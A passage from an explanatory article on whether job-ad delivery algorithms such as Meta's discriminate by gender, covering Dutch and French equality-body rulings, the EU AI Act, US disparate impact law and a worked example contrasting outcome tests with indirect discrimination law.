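The ruling's treatment of gender data is puzzling. According to the passage Dotto quotes, Meta acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. In the Breeze case, the Institute ruled out direct discrimination because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity. An algorithm that does use gender seems closer to direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify under European law. The Institute may have reasoned that gender was one input among many, and that nobody had shown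 it to be decisive for any advert.

### The French ruling, and what the rulings can force

France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint by two French women's organisations working with Global Witness. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the body's finding that Facebook's system treats women and men differently, and that this amounts to indirect sex discrimination. Treating women and men differently also sounds like direct discrimination.

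The decision gave Meta three months to make the display of job adverts non-discriminatory. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the decision was a recommendation addressed to Meta Ireland and Facebook France. Meta rejected it in early November. HCAMag quotes a statement in which the company disagreed with the decision and said it was "assessing our options", without giving reasons.

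Neither ruling is binding, but experts cited by Dotto say a court will have to consider the Institute's findings if someone takes the Dutch case further. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told CNN that the ruling could also lead to fines from the data protection regulator or to orders to change specific algorithms.

The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) sets out what the French body can do when an organisation doesn't follow a recommendation. The body can order the organisation to act by a deadline and, if it still doesn't act, publish a special report that names it. These steps became available in January 2026, when the original three months ended. They work through publicity, since the body cannot impose a decision on the parties as a court can.

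A 2026 Council of Europe recommendation on equality and AI also affects how easily people can bring and prove such cases. According to Lütz, it deals with the burden of proof and with equality bodies' access to information. It isn't binding either, but the European Court of Human Rights could take it into account when interpreting the law.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its list of high-risk uses includes placing targeted job adverts. Companies that build high-risk systems will have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. In March 2026, before negotiations with the member states, the European Parliament voted for these requirements to apply from 2 December 2027. It also voted to let companies collect sensitive data to detect bias in lower-risk systems. This would help with audits like LinkedIn's, which require data on who belongs to which group.

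### Unequal effects in American law

The United States has a similar doctrine, disparate impact. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employment practice with unequal effects can be unlawful even if nobody intended them, unless the employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. But the federal government has turned against the doctrine. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give such cases low priority, and the Justice Department's 2026 conclusion about the employment commission's guidelines went further. The order and the guidelines don't change the statute, and workers can still sue under it themselves. Title VII also mainly covers employers, employment agencies and unions, so it is less certain whether it applies to a platform that displays other companies' adverts.

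State and local laws may reach platforms more directly. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying*, Brody (2025), who used to lead the legal team that developed the case, describes a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., over college adverts that Meta allegedly steered to users by race. In July 2025 the court refused to dismiss it, holding that the allegations, if proven, would amount to both intentional discrimination and unlawful unequal effects under the District's Human Rights Act. It also held that failing to describe the advertising system accurately could be a deceptive trade practice.

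Meta again argues that it shows people the adverts most relevant to them, and that any discrepancies will even out at scale. Brody answers with the Supreme Court's railway cases. In *Henderson v. United States* (1950), the Court held that limited demand from Black passengers did not justify discrimination, because it is no answer to a passenger who is denied service that "on the average, persons like him are served". By the same reasoning, a woman who wants to be a mechanic has a complaint even if most women don't want to be one.

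This is a strong argument against an algorithm that uses gender, or a close proxy, to predict what someone wants. It is weaker against one that learns from each person's own searches and clicks, since a woman then misses the advert because of her own behaviour rather than an average for people like her. Most real systems combine the two, because they use similar users' behaviour to fill gaps in each user's data.

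### Passing an outcome test and still discriminating

An outcome test and the law on indirect discrimination compare different things, so a platform can satisfy one and not the other. Suppose a job advert could go to 1,000 women and 1,000 men. The algorithm predicts clicks with perfect accuracy and shows the advert to everyone with at least a 2% chance of clicking, which is 400 men and 100 women. The marginal woman and the marginal man both have a 2% chance, so the algorithm passes the outcome test.

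A court or equality body would begin with the disadvantage. The algorithm shows the advert to 10% of women and 40% of men, a ratio of 0.25, which could well be enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination. The accurate scores would then support part of the platform's justification, because they are evidence that the algorithm is an appropriate way to find interested people.

They don't show that it is necessary. Suppose both groups click 4% of the time on average, so the 500 views produce 20 clicks. The platform could take 50 views from men with a 2% chance of clicking and give them to women just below the threshold, with a 1.8% chance. It would lose 0.1 of a click on average, or 0.5% of the total. The number of women who see the advert would rise from 100 to 150, and the ratio of women to men from 0.25 to 0.43.

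This is a general feature of accurate scores. People just below the threshold are almost as promising as those just above it, so the first few changes sacrifice very little. Each further change sacrifices more, as the platform adds women with lower chances and drops men with higher ones. The argument over necessity would be about how many of these changes the platform should make. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that current law gives no rules on how to measure discrimination in digital systems, so there is no set ratio at which the obligation stops.

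Failing an outcome test, by contrast, is useful evidence against the platform. If the scores underrate women, a more accurate algorithm would show them more adverts and get more clicks, so the platform could hardly argue that it needed the less accurate one.

The algorithm's share also matters when a company chooses a remedy, because European law limits positive discrimination (measures that favour a disadvantaged group). In 2019 Eindhoven University of Technology reserved all its academic vacancies for women for a limited period. The Dutch Institute ruled that this went too far and approved a narrower version for disciplines in which fewer than 35% of the staff were women.

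Breeze worried about this rule and asked whether raising dark-skinned users' chances would count as favouring them. The Institute said it would not, because the change would only remove a disadvantage the algorithm had created. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite legal research by Weerts and colleagues that also supports the general principle that correcting a biased system isn't positive discrimination.

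However, the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on such corrections, and Weerts and colleagues expect that courts following its existing decisions would probably treat them as quotas. A quota is lawful only under strict conditions, for example if it only breaks ties between candidates. A platform that can show that its scores underrate women therefore has a safer legal basis for raising those scores than one that wants to offset inequality that arose elsewhere.
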